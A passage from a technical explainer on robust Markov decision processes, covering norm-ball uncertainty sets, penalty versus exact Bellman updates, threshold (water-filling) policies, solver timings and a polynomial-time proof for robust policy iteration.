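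For the nominal row $(0,0.7,0.2,0.1)$ and an L2 radius of 0.1, the first probability stays at zero. The adversary moves about 0.071 of probability from the second successor to the fourth, for a loss of 0.57. The penalty would be 0.77 because it allows the first probability to become negative.

The three updates look different, but they solve the same dual problem. Introduce a number $\mu(s')\ge 0$ for each successor as a price on making its probability negative. With these prices in place, the adversary can range over the plain ball again, and the penalty form applies with $v-\mu$ in place of $v$:

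$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')=\max_{\mu\ge 0}\Big[\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\big(v(s')-\mu(s')\big)-\beta_{sa}\,\kappa_q(v-\mu)\Big].$$

At the optimum, $\mu(s')$ can be positive only if the worst row gives $s'$ zero probability. So the exact form is the penalty form with a truncated value vector, which lowers the values of some successors that have zero probability in the worst row.

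- For L1, the truncation is a cap. With $\beta=1.0$ in the original example, the values become $(8,8,4,0)$. Their expected value is 6.4 and their dispersion is 4, which gives the worst-case value of 2.4 found above.
- For L∞ with $\beta=0.35$, only the second successor is empty, and its value drops from 8 to 4. The best successor still has a probability of 0.05 and keeps its value of 10. The result is $6.0-0.35\times10=2.5$.
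- In the sparse L2 example, the unreachable first successor drops from 10 to 4, the mean of the other three values. It then adds nothing to the dispersion, which falls from 7.68 to 5.66.

*Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms* (Clavier, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also restricts the ball to valid distributions, and its dual problems include a dispersion of the values too.

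Truncating the ball makes the worst case harder to compute and estimate. The best $\mu$ depends on the nominal row, so the same dispersion can no longer be used for every state-action pair. The worst case also no longer depends on the nominal probabilities only through an average, so a single observed transition doesn't give an unbiased estimate of it. This is a good reason to tolerate the penalty form in model-free learning.

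### Transitions that cannot happen

Requiring probabilities to be nonnegative stops the adversary from taking more probability from a successor than that successor has. Under this constraint alone, the adversary can still give probability to a successor that the action can't reach.

In an example from Behzadian and colleagues, six successors have values −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and nominal probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, the adversary adds 0.1 to the probability of each of the three worst successors, including the one with nominal probability zero. The resulting row is a valid distribution, and the penalty form and the exact form both give a loss of 0.9. If the first successor is truly unreachable, however, the loss should be only 0.6.

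Kumar and colleagues handle this case by computing the dispersion over the permitted successors only. This requires dropping the forbidden successors from the value vector altogether. A general formula in their appendix instead sets those successors' values to zero, which can distort the result. If the permitted values are 10, 8 and 4, the L1 dispersion should be 3, but an added zero makes it 5. Their explicit L1 formula correctly leaves the forbidden successors out.

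Restricting the dispersion to permitted successors isn't always enough, because the ball can still include negative probabilities for those successors. The safe option is to run the exact update over the permitted successors, as Asadi and colleagues do.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the values are across the whole model. Suppose a robot moves on a large grid with a goal worth 100 and a pit worth 0. It is far from both, and the four cells it can reach have values 72, 70, 70 and 68. Its intended move takes it to the best cell with probability 0.85 and to each of the others with probability 0.05. At an L1 radius of 0.1, the three treatments give very different losses in expected next-state value:

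| Treatment | What the adversary does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty form, all states | Takes 0.05 from the goal, adds it to the pit | 5.0 |
| Exact form, all states | Takes 0.05 from the best neighbour, adds it to the pit | 3.6 |
| Exact form, permitted successors | Takes 0.05 from the best neighbour, adds it to the worst | 0.2 |

If the robot is next to the pit, so that the pit replaces the cell worth 68, the loss over permitted successors rises from 0.2 to 3.6, while the other two losses stay the same. Only that treatment gives the robot a reason to keep away from the edge.

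If every state-action pair has the same radius, the optimal policy for the nominal model remains optimal under the penalty form over all states. The penalty subtracts the same number from every action in every state, which lowers all the values equally and leaves their dispersion unchanged. For sa-rectangular balls to change the policy, the radii must differ between pairs, some nominal probabilities must be small enough that the ball would let them go negative, or some transitions must be forbidden.

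Forbidding a transition whose nominal probability is zero is right if the rules of the problem exclude it, but overconfident if it just hasn't been observed yet. A transition with a probability of 3% has about a 5% chance of going unseen in 100 tries. When a transition might only be unobserved, the plain ball reflects the uncertainty better, though it also lets the adversary send the agent to any state in the model.

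A reasonable compromise is to list the physically possible successors, whether or not they appear in the data, and restrict the ball to distributions over them. Some divergences, used instead of a norm to measure distance, exclude all new transitions by definition, so this choice is unavailable with them.

### How small does the radius have to be?

Ho and colleagues object that the regularisation approach in the 2021 paper by Derman, Geist and Mannor can produce overly conservative policies, because the worst-case probabilities "may neither be non-negative nor add up to 1". They also object that the radius has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states.

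In the 2021 version and its 2023 extension, the ball can contain rows whose probabilities don't sum to one. Kumar and coauthors' corrected version excludes these rows. Both versions allow negative probabilities whenever the radius is too large for the nominal row.

The radius objection involves two separate limits that Derman and colleagues impose. One is the contraction bound from the previous section. With $S$ states, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt S$ for L2 and like $1/S$ for L∞, which is even harsher than Ho and colleagues suggest. For L1, it doesn't depend on the number of states.

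The other limit is the smallest nominal probability in the state. Derman and coauthors write it as a minimum over pairs of non-negative unit vectors and call its interpretation unclear. Each pair gives a weighted sum of the nominal probabilities, with weights that sum to at least one. The minimum therefore can't fall below the smallest probability, and putting all the weight on that probability attains it. This limit ensures that raising the state values never lowers the result of an update, the property that failed above when the unreachable successor improved. In a sparse model the smallest probability is zero, so their theory covers no positive radius.

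Kumar and coauthors drop both limits, but they require the whole ball to be valid, which can be just as restrictive. In a row with $n$ possible successors, the smallest probability is at most $1/n$, so the whole L2 ball is valid only up to a radius of roughly $1/n$. With 100 successors, that is about 0.01. However, $n$ counts only permitted successors, not all states. If an action leads to four neighbouring cells with equal probability, the L2 radius can be as large as 0.29, however big the grid is.

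Using the corrected penalty beyond its valid range also brings back the contraction problem. The rows still sum to one, but some entries are negative, and a row's absolute values can sum to as much as $1+\beta S^{1/q}$. The standard argument then guarantees convergence only under the same contraction bound that Derman and coauthors needed. The exact updates contract with factor $\gamma$ at any radius.

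## Why can the best policy be random when actions share one ball?

With sa-rectangular balls, each action has its own radius, and some single action always attains the best robust value. With an s-rectangular ball, all the actions in a state share one radius, so the more the adversary perturbs one action, the less it can perturb the others. The agent can exploit this by randomising over actions.

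Suppose a state has two actions that both have the nominal row $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$ over successors worth $(10,8,4,0)$, and that they share an L1 budget of 0.1. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary uses the whole budget on it and lowers the expected value by 0.5, as before. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the adversary can still lower one action's value by 0.5, but the agent chooses that action only half the time, so the expected loss is 0.25. Splitting the budget equally doesn't help the adversary, because each action then loses 0.25 and the expected loss is the same.

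This works because the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but must commit before the action is drawn. If it could see the action first, it would take the full 0.5 every time. The argument doesn't require a real opponent. A shared budget represents the assumption that the total estimation error in a state is limited, and mixing limits how much the agent depends on any one estimate. Against a single known model, a mix is never better than the best action in it, so mixing improves only the worst case.

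Ho and colleagues point out that the same effect occurs in one-off decisions under uncertainty, where other papers have studied it, including *"Dice"-sion-Making under Uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019).

### A penalty on predictable policies

To find the worst case for a given policy, imagine that the adversary first divides its budget and gives each action $a$ a radius $\beta_a$. In a stacked vector, the $p$-th powers of the entries add up across actions, so the division has to satisfy $\sum_a\beta_a^p\le\beta_s^p$. Each action then has a ball of its own. As long as the rows stay valid, the adversary lowers that action's expected next-state value by $\beta_a\kappa_q(v)$, where $\kappa_q(v)$ is the dispersion of the state values. The agent takes the action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the total loss is

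$$\kappa_q(v)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\beta_a\;\le\;\beta_s\,\kappa_q(v)\,\|\pi_s\|_q .$$

The bound is Hölder's inequality again, this time over actions instead of successors. For finite $p>1$, the adversary attains it with $\beta_a=\beta_s\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\|\pi_s\|_q\big)^{q-1}$. If the rewards in a state are also uncertain and share a budget $\alpha_s$ in the same norm, they add a loss of $\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q$. Write

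$$Q(s,a)=R_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad \sigma=\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\kappa_q(v).$$

The robust update for a fixed policy is then

$$(T^\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\sigma\,\|\pi_s\|_q .$$

Kumar and colleagues proved this by the same division of the budget.

The q-norm of the action probabilities is 1 for a deterministic policy and falls to $A^{-1/p}$ for an even mix of $A$ actions. With four actions, an even mix therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter for L1 and to a half for L2. The adversary's best response for L1 is to use the full radius on the most likely action, while for L2 it is to perturb each action in proportion to its probability. The shared L∞ ball is also sa-rectangular, so the adversary can use the full radius on every action at once, and the penalty is the same for all policies.

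The dispersion and the policy norm have the same exponent only because one norm covers the whole stacked vector. We can choose the exponents separately, since the dispersion depends on how the ball measures changes within a row and the policy norm depends on how the budget adds up across actions. Behzadian and colleagues measure each row's deviation in L∞ but limit the sum of these deviations over the actions. Under the penalty form, this gives $\kappa_1(v)$ times the largest action probability, so the best policy can be random even though the rows use the L∞ norm.

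### Water-filling

To improve the policy, the agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi_s}\;\Big[\langle\pi_s,Q_s\rangle-\sigma\|\pi_s\|_q\Big].$$

Derman and coauthors used a general-purpose solver for this step, but it can be solved directly. The quantity $\sigma\|\pi_s\|_q$ is the most an adversary can reduce the agent's expected action value by subtracting amounts $d(a)\ge0$ with $\|d\|_p\le\sigma$ from the action values. The agent and the adversary are therefore playing a game with payoff $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,(Q(s,a)-d(a))$. The payoff is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem the game's value is the same whichever player commits first.

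Let the adversary go first. The agent then takes the action with the highest remaining value, so the adversary wants to make that value as low as possible. The cheapest way to bring it down to a level $x$ is to cut every action above $x$ to exactly $x$ and leave the rest alone. The lowest level the adversary can afford is the one that uses up its budget:

$$\Big(\sum_a\max\{Q(s,a)-x,\,0\}^p\Big)^{1/p}=\sigma .$$

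This $x$ is the new value of the state. The left side is zero when $x$ equals the highest action value, and at least $\sigma$ when $x$ is $\sigma$ below it. It rises steadily as $x$ falls between these two points, so repeatedly halving the interval finds the solution.

The agent's probabilities have to make these cuts the adversary's best response. The adversary cuts each action in proportion to $\pi(a\mid s)^{q-1}$, and $1/(q-1)=p-1$, so

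$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\max\{Q(s,a)-x,\,0\}^{\,p-1}.$$

For $p=1$, this means equal probabilities for all actions above $x$. Kumar and colleagues call these threshold policies and derive them with Lagrange multipliers. Their result generalises one for $p=2$ that Anava and Levy published in 2016, in work on nearest-neighbour prediction. The name "water-filling" comes from water poured over an uneven floor, which fills the low parts up to a common level. Here the adversary instead cuts the peaks down to a common level.

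With three actions valued at $Q=(10,9,4)$ and $\sigma=2$, the level $x$ under L1 solves $(10-x)+(9-x)=2$, which gives 8.5. Under L2, it solves $(10-x)^2+(9-x)^2=4$, which gives 8.18. Under L∞, the largest cut is 2, so the level is $10-2=8$.

| Ball | Adversary's cuts | New value $x$ | Best mix | Value under the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 8.50 | 50% / 50% / 0 | 9.50 |
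| L2 | (1.82, 0.82, 0) | 8.18 | 69% / 31% / 0 | 9.69 |
| L∞ | (2, 1, 0) | 8.00 | 100% / 0 / 0 | 10.00 |

Always taking the first action has a worst case of 8 with all three balls. With the L1 ball, mixing actions raises the worst case by 0.5 but loses 0.5 if the nominal model is right. With the L2 ball, mixing raises the worst case by 0.18 but loses 0.31 under the nominal model. The table holds $\sigma$ fixed to isolate the effect of the policy norm. If the radii were equal instead, $\sigma$ would also grow with $p$, because the dispersion does.

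### When does the agent start to mix?

With several actions, the agent includes the $k$-th best once $\sigma^p$ exceeds the sum of $(Q_i-Q_k)^p$ over the better actions. For any $p$, it includes the second-best action once $\sigma$ exceeds that action's gap to the best one, which is 1 in the example. Below that, the best policy is deterministic even though the actions share a ball. The third action is much worse, so the agent includes it only once $\sigma$ exceeds 11 for L1 or about 7.8 for L2.

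The norms also differ in how an action enters the policy. Suppose the third action's value rises gradually from 4. With the L2 ball, the agent starts to use the action when its value reaches 8.18, with a probability that is close to zero at first. With the L1 ball, the agent ignores the action until its value reaches 8.5, then immediately gives it a third of the probability. A small error in an estimated action value can therefore change an L1 policy a lot, although it hardly changes the policy's robust value.

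### The formulas for L1 and L2

If only the top $k$ actions are above the level $x$, the L1 equation is linear and gives $x=(Q_1+\dots+Q_k-\sigma)/k$. The correct $k$ maximizes this value. In the example, $k=1$, $2$ and $3$ give 8, 8.5 and 7, so $k=2$ and the level is 8.5.

For L2 the equation is quadratic. Let $m_k$ be the mean of the top $k$ values and $V_k=\sum_{i\le k}(Q_i-m_k)^2$ the sum of their squared distances from it. Then

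$$\sum_{i\le k}(Q_i-x)^2=k\,(m_k-x)^2+V_k=\sigma^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=m_k-\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2-V_k}{k}} .$$

The other root lies above the mean, so it can't be below all $k$ values. With the top two actions, $m_2=9.5$ and $V_2=0.5$, so $x=9.5-\sqrt{1.75}=8.18$.

The search for $k$ starts with the best action alone and adds the next best as long as its value is above the current level. The first level is $10-2=8$. The second action has value 9, so it is added and the L2 level rises to 8.18. The third has value 4, which is below 8.18, so the search stops.

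Anyone implementing this from Kumar and colleagues' pseudocode should check it against the equations. The L2 line in the main text has a misplaced square and would return about −62 here, while the appendix version has the right formula. The stopping rule in their lemma is correct, but the pseudocode loops compare the level with the last action added instead of the next one. On this example, the L1 loop would include the third action and return 7, and the L2 loop would take the square root of a negative number.

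### Threshold policies and softmax

Random policies are also common in reinforcement learning because of entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus $\tau H(\pi_s)$ to the objective, usually to keep the agent exploring. Here $H(\pi_s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is the entropy of the action probabilities. The best policy is then a softmax, $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how random it is. Kumar and colleagues compare their policy norm to this bonus, since both favour spreading probability across actions, and an even mix most of all.

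A softmax policy gives every action some probability, however bad the action is. With $\tau=1.26$, it divides the example's top two actions in nearly the same ratio as the L2 policy, but it also takes the third action 0.6% of the time, and even that small share could matter if the action were dangerous. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues had already named giving bad actions zero probability as an advantage of threshold policies. A softmax also randomises at any positive temperature, whereas a threshold policy stays deterministic until the penalty exceeds the gap between the best two actions.

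They also respond differently to a change of units. Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies the action values and the dispersion by ten. If $\alpha_s$ is rescaled too, the threshold policy doesn't change, but a softmax with a fixed temperature becomes almost deterministic. People usually choose $\tau$ by hand, often with one value for all states, while the radii and the state values determine $\sigma$, which can differ from state to state.

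The general shape of this policy isn't new, at least for L2, because subtracting a multiple of the *squared* 2-norm of the policy also gives probabilities proportional to the excess over a threshold. Kumar and colleagues believed that this type of policy was new, but what they added was a derivation from an uncertainty set, which determines how strong the penalty should be. They also suggest that the robustness could help policies generalise, but their experiments measure how long the updates take and don't test this.

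### Is a shared ball less conservative?

Kumar et al. and Ho et al. both describe s-rectangular sets as less conservative than sa-rectangular ones. For norm balls, whether this holds depends on the choice of shared radius.

Suppose each of $A$ actions has its own ball of radius $\beta$. If every deviation is at its limit, the stacked deviation has norm $A^{1/p}\beta$. The set made of separate balls therefore lies inside a shared ball of radius $A^{1/p}\beta$, and it contains the shared ball of radius $\beta$.

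Comparing the two kinds of set at the same $\beta$ is unfair because sharing reduces the adversary's budget. To correct for this, Clavier and colleagues rescale the shared radius to $A^{1/p}\beta$, which multiplies it by $A$ for L1, $\sqrt A$ for L2 and 1 for L∞. But the rescaled shared ball contains every model in the separate balls, so its robust values can never be higher than theirs.

The three-action example shows how much the scaling matters. With separate balls that cost each action 2, the best robust value is 8.

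| Ball | Separate balls | Shared, same radius | Shared, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8.00 | 8.50 | 6.50 |
| L2 | 8.00 | 8.18 | 7.10 |
| L∞ | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The better argument for s-rectangular sets is that they can be less conservative. Suppose the data support a limit on the total squared error over all actions in a state. A shared L2 ball imposes exactly this limit. To cover the same models, an sa-rectangular set must allow each action the full error limit, so it also includes models in which every action's row has the maximum error at once.

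However, separate balls fitted directly to the data need smaller radii. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with five equally likely successors and 1,000 observed transitions. By the usual normal approximation, a shared L2 ball needs a radius of about 0.106 to contain all the true rows with probability 95%. Ten separate balls need radii of about 0.054 each to jointly contain them with the same probability. The shared ball then penalises a deterministic policy about twice as heavily. Its penalty is smaller only when $\|\pi_s\|_2$ is below about 0.52, which takes an even mix of at least four actions. So with radii fitted this way, sharing helps in states with several actions of similar value, but it can make the agent more cautious where one action is clearly best.

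### Exact updates by bisection and projection

The policy-norm penalty relies on every action losing $\beta_a\kappa_q(v)$ for a budget of $\beta_a$. That condition fails when the adversary would have to push a successor's probability below zero to cause the full loss. It can also fail when some transitions are impossible, because actions with different permitted successors have different dispersions.

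Kumar and colleagues avoid the second problem by defining forbidden successors per state instead of per action. On a grid, this would let the adversary send a robot that tries to move left into the cell on its right, since another action can reach that cell. If the balls over the permitted successors contain only valid rows, a simple remedy is to give each action its own dispersion $\kappa_a$ and replace $\kappa_q(v)\|\pi_s\|_q$ with the q-norm of the products $\pi(a\mid s)\,\kappa_a$.

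When the rows can hit zero, Ho and colleagues use the same reversal of the game as in the water-filling argument. The adversary again tries to hold every action at or below some level $\theta$, but the cost of doing so now comes from an optimisation over valid rows:

$$D_a(\theta)=\min_{\rho\in\Delta(\mathcal S)}\Big\{\|\rho-P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_p^p\;:\;R_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,v(s')\le\theta\Big\}.$$

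This is a projection, because it finds the distribution closest to the nominal row among those that bring the action down to $\theta$. The adversary can hold the agent to $\theta$ exactly when $\sum_a D_a(\theta)\le\beta_s^p$. The update for one state is then a search for the lowest affordable level:

1. Start with an interval that contains the new value. The highest nominal action value is an upper limit. For a lower limit, work out what each action would be worth if it always led to the worst successor, and take the highest of these numbers.
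2. Try the midpoint $\theta$. Actions already at or below it cost nothing. For each of the others, compute the projection.
3. Add up the costs. If the total is within the budget, $\theta$ becomes the upper limit, and otherwise it becomes the lower limit. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

Each projection finds the smallest radius at which the value falls to a given target, whereas the exact update for a single action finds the lowest value within a given radius. For plain L1 and L2 balls, the row changes in the same way as before, but the target value now determines how far. Ho and colleagues also allow different weights for different successors, and distances other than norms, provided that the distances are convex and are summed over the actions.

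A small example shows how the exact form can change the policy. Let the successors be worth $(10,8,4,0)$, with no rewards or discounting. Action A has the nominal row $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$ and an expected value of 7.2. Action B has the nominal row $(0,0.7,0.2,0.1)$ and an expected value of 6.4. The two actions share an L1 budget of 0.5. Each unit of budget lowers A's expected value by 5 but B's by only 4, because B never reaches the successor worth 10.

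| Level tried | Cost for A | Cost for B | Total | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.42 | No |
| 5.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 | No |
| 6.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 | Yes |
| 5.85 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 | Yes |

It converges to 5.64. The penalty form penalizes both actions at the rate of 5 and gives 5.55, with an even mix. In the exact solution, the agent takes A with probability $4/9$ and B with probability $5/9$. Unlike a threshold policy, it favors the action with the *lower* nominal value, because the adversary can do less damage to that action per unit of budget.

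The projections also determine the probabilities. At the final level, each action's probability is proportional to the rate at which its cost $D_a$ rises as the level falls. The rates here are $1/5$ for A and $1/4$ for B, so their probabilities are in the ratio 4 to 5. If a cost curve has a kink at that level, any rate between the slopes on its two sides gives an optimal mix. In the penalty form, the cost is $\big((Q(s,a)-x)/(\gamma\kappa_q(v))\big)^p$ when only the transitions are uncertain. Its slope is proportional to $(Q(s,a)-x)^{p-1}$, which gives the threshold policy again.

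## How are whole problems solved, and how fast?

A single robust Bellman update only improves a guess at the state values, so an algorithm must repeat the update to solve a whole problem. Robust value iteration starts from any vector of values and updates every state in repeated passes, called sweeps, until the values settle.

Robustness doesn't change the number of sweeps much, because the exact robust operator contracts with the same factor $\gamma$ as the ordinary one. Any large increase in computation must therefore come from the work within each sweep. Each extra digit of accuracy takes 22 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 229 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the last sweep changed no value by more than $\delta$, the new values are within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the robust values, so the sweeps can stop once this bound is small enough. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $99\delta$, so the error can be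 much larger than the last change.

### The cost of a sweep

An ordinary sweep takes about $S^2A$ operations, since it averages over $S$ next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs. The penalty form adds the dispersion of the values, which one computation per sweep provides for all the pairs. If the actions in a state share a ball, the update also has to sort them. Kumar and colleagues give these costs, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance of the numerical searches:

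| Problem | Operations per sweep |
|---|---|
| Not robust | $S^2A$ |
| Separate balls, L1, L2 or L∞ | $S^2A$ |
| Shared ball, L∞ | $S^2A$ |
| Shared ball, L1 or L2 | $S^2A+SA\log A$ |
| Separate balls, other $p$ | $S^2A+S\log(S/\epsilon)$ |
| Shared ball, other $p$ | $S^2A+SA\log(A/\epsilon)$ |

With 100 states and 10 actions, the first term is 100,000 and sorting the actions adds about 3,300. This overhead becomes negligible as the number of states grows.

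They also timed the updates on a laptop, using randomly generated models with 10 to 100 states and 10 or 20 actions. The discount factor was 0.9 and every radius was 0.1. As a multiple of the non-robust time, the results were:

| Method | Relative time |
|---|---|
| Closed forms, L1, L2 and L∞ | 1.16 to 3.04 |
| Numerical search, separate balls, $p=5$ or $10$ | 3.3 to 5.6 |
| Numerical search, shared ball, $p=5$ or $10$ | 33 to 89 |
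| Linear programming, separate L1 or L∞ balls | 1,374 to 16,714 |
| General-purpose optimisers, shared L1 ball | 72,625 to 4,904,004 |

The last row covers only models of up to 50 states because no time is given for the 100-state model. Each numerical search takes 30 to 50 steps. A sweep with separate balls needs one search, to compute the dispersion, while a sweep with a shared ball also needs one in every state. The averages come from a few runs, so small differences mean little.

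The fast and slow methods may not have solved the same problem. The closed forms compute the penalty form, which is exact only if the adversary's row has no negative entries. With 30 or more states, the smallest probability in a row is at most $1/30$, or about 0.033, and an L1 adversary with a radius of 0.1 can take 0.05 from any one successor, so the ball must contain rows with negative entries. In random models of this size, the adversary's row will often be one of them. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether their linear programmes required probabilities to be non-negative. If they did, the slow method solved the exact problem and the fast one solved a more pessimistic approximation to it. Otherwise, both solved the penalty form.

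Most of the gap in the table comes from calling a general-purpose solver for each state-action pair, up to 2,000 times per sweep, so the timings are not evidence that the penalty form is thousands of times faster than the exact form. For separate L1 balls, the exact update only needs the states sorted by value, and the same order serves every pair. One sort per sweep and one pass per pair take $S\log S+S^2A$ operations, which is the same order as a non-robust sweep. The same holds for the L∞ transfer procedure. With separate L1 or L∞ balls, computing time is therefore a weak reason to prefer the penalty form.

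### Exact updates for shared balls

A shared ball makes the exact update harder because the adversary also has to divide its budget among the actions. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used commercial solvers for this problem, writing it as a linear programme or a conic programme, which also allows curved constraints. Ho and colleagues put the practical running time of the standard solution methods at about $A^3S^3$. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 times as long as a non-robust sweep.

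*Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) replaced the solver with the homotopy method for L1 balls. For each action, the curve of worst-case value against radius is made of straight segments, so a list of breakpoints describes it. Inverting the curve gives the radius needed to lower the action's worst-case value to any given level. The algorithm adds these radii over the actions and finds the value at which the total equals the shared budget. Behzadian and colleagues adapted the method to L∞ balls. The method doesn't carry over to L2 because it relies on straight segments.

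Partial policy iteration, by the same three authors, reduces the number of slow updates. Choosing a better policy requires solving a game between the agent and the adversary, but evaluating a fixed policy involves only the adversary's choices. The algorithm therefore does several evaluation sweeps for each change of policy. It evaluates early policies roughly, since it will soon replace them, and later ones more precisely. Kaufman and Schaefer proposed a similar scheme for separate balls in 2013.

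For L2 balls, Grand-Clément and Kroer (2021) combine approximate value iteration with small gradient-like steps for both players, instead of solving each update fully. Their algorithm was faster than value iteration with commercial solvers.

The bisection and projection method in the 2026 paper of Ho and colleagues covers both norms. These are its costs, without the factor for the number of bisection steps:

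| Shared ball | One projection | One sweep | Previous best sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | $S\log S$ | $S^2A\log S$ | $S^3A\log S$ |
| Weighted L2 | $S^2$ | $S^3A$ | none listed |

A weighted norm multiplies the deviation in each successor state's probability by a weight, so the same size of change can use more of the budget for some successors than for others.

For L1, linear programming duality turns the projection into a maximisation over a single number, the multiplier on the action's expected value. The objective is again piecewise linear, with at most $2S-3$ breakpoints. The algorithm sorts the successors, finds all the breakpoints in order and picks the best one.

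The L2 projection has to find the two numbers $t$ and $\omega$ in the formula for the worst row, $\max\{0,P_0-t(v-\omega)\}$. One equation makes the row sum to one, and the other makes its expected value equal the target. The first equation determines $\omega$ for every $t$, and computing this curve of $\omega$ against $t$ takes at most $2S$ steps of about $S$ operations each. Only the second equation depends on the level that the bisection is testing, so the algorithm can compute the curve once per action and reuse it at every level.

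### Measured speed

Ho and colleagues compared their C++ code with three commercial solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and MOSEK, each limited to one processor thread. On random models with up to 100 states, their code was 240 to 1,500 times faster than the solvers for a single L1 projection and 40 to 1,200 times faster for a single L2 projection. For the complete update of a state, it was 10 to 430 times faster for L1 and 4 to 260 times faster for L2. The speedup is smaller here because the solvers are given the game with the adversary moving first, which is one optimisation problem per state and needs no bisection.

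The most useful comparison is the time to solve a whole problem by value iteration, here in seconds at $\gamma=0.99$:

| Problem | New L1 | Homotopy L1 | Best solver, L1 | New L2 | Best solver, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 states, 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.76 | 0.43 | 15.28 |
| Random, 100 states, 10 actions | 23 | 379 | 1,081 | 161 | 834 |
| Random, 100 states, 100 actions | 104 | 4,241 | 16,941 | 590 | 10,014 |
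| Taxi benchmark | 560 | 31 | 7,870 | 626 | 16,072 |

On the largest random model, the new L1 method finishes in under two minutes, compared with 71 minutes for the homotopy method and 4.7 hours for the best solver. But the homotopy method is faster on all 15 standard benchmark problems, which include grid worlds, inventory control and blackjack, so Ho and colleagues understate its advantage when they call it "competitive on smaller instances". On Taxi, the slowest benchmark, in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger, the homotopy method is 18 times faster.

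A likely reason is sparsity. In the random models, every action can lead to 30% of the states, while many benchmark actions lead to only one or a few. If an action has one nominal successor, an unweighted L1 adversary can only move probability from it to the worst state, so the homotopy curve is a single segment, while the new method still has to bisect and project. The 2018 method looks like the better choice for L1 problems with sparse transitions, and the new one is better for dense models. Homotopy can't be used for L2 problems.

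### Policy iteration

Value iteration converges to the robust values but may never reach them exactly, whereas robust policy iteration can stop at the exact answer. Policy iteration evaluates the current policy against its worst-case model, switches each state to the action with the best worst-case value, and repeats until no switch helps.

The evaluation step can use policy iteration too, with the adversary in the agent's role. The adversary starts with some model and solves a system of linear equations for the policy's values under it. It then replaces every row with the worst row for those values. It repeats these two steps until the rows stop changing, at which point it has found the worst model.

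In the earlier two-state example, solving the equations again with the worst row lowers both values, but the first state still has the higher one. The worst row therefore stays the same, and the evaluation finishes after two linear systems. Value iteration from zero needs 79 sweeps to get within 0.001 of the same values. But each linear system takes about $S^3$ operations, so policy iteration isn't always faster.

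Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for an ordinary MDP with a fixed discount factor. This means that the number of arithmetic operations grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities and rewards have, and that the numbers in the calculation stay reasonably short. Hansen and coauthors extended the result to two-player turn-based games in 2013.

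A robust MDP with separate L∞ balls is such a game if the adversary gets one action for every corner of each ball. But a ball can have up to 184,756 corners with 20 successors and more than $10^{14}$ with 50, so the earlier results don't give a polynomial bound. Behzadian and colleagues had claimed one without proof. Asadi and colleagues call this an oversight and prove a polynomial bound in their 2026 paper.

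### Why the adversary must stop

The difficult part of the proof concerns the evaluation of a fixed policy. Let $P^*$ be the worst model, $v^*$ the policy's robust values and $P_t$ the adversary's model after $t$ rounds. Take a state $s$, a good successor $j$ and a bad successor $i$. Written for rewards instead of costs, the proof's potential function is

$$f_t(s,i,j)=\min\big\{P^*(i\mid s)-P_t(i\mid s),\;P_t(j\mid s)-P^*(j\mid s)\big\}\,\big(v^*(j)-v^*(i)\big).$$

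The first factor is the discrepancy, which is the probability mass the adversary still has to move from $j$ to $i$. The second is the damage per unit of mass moved.

The potentials bound the error in the policy's values. With $n$ states, the largest error is at least $\gamma$ times any one potential and at most $n^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest potential. The upper bound holds because at most $n^2$ transfers turn a current row into the final one, and their effects add up over the discounted future.

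Each round also multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. After enough rounds, the error is too small for the old discrepancy to remain, so the discrepancy behind the largest potential must have at least halved. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, this takes about 116 rounds.

This doesn't yet bound the total, since a number can be halved forever. But the discrepancies can take only certain values. In a row from the L∞ transfer procedure, every entry except one has only a few possible values, determined by its nominal probability and the radius, and the remaining entry makes the row sum to 1. Each discrepancy is therefore a combination of a few given numbers, added and subtracted with small whole-number coefficients.

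There are exponentially many such combinations, but many are similar in size. Asadi and colleagues compare their leading bits, the positions of the first 1 in binary. For example, adding or subtracting 1 and 1,000 can give 1, 999, 1,000 and 1,001. The last three all lie between 512 and 1,023, so the four numbers have only two distinct leading bits. In general, combinations of $n$ numbers have at most on the order of $n\log n$ distinct leading bits. Every halving lowers the leading bit, so each choice of $s$, $i$ and $j$ can go through only that many halvings. There are $n^3$ such choices, so the adversary has to stop after at most on the order of $n^4\log n$ blocks of rounds.

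Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics research that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, independently found a stronger bound on leading bits shortly after the authors proved theirs. The policy iteration result doesn't need the stronger bound, but the paper includes it for its mathematical interest and as a record of an AI contribution.

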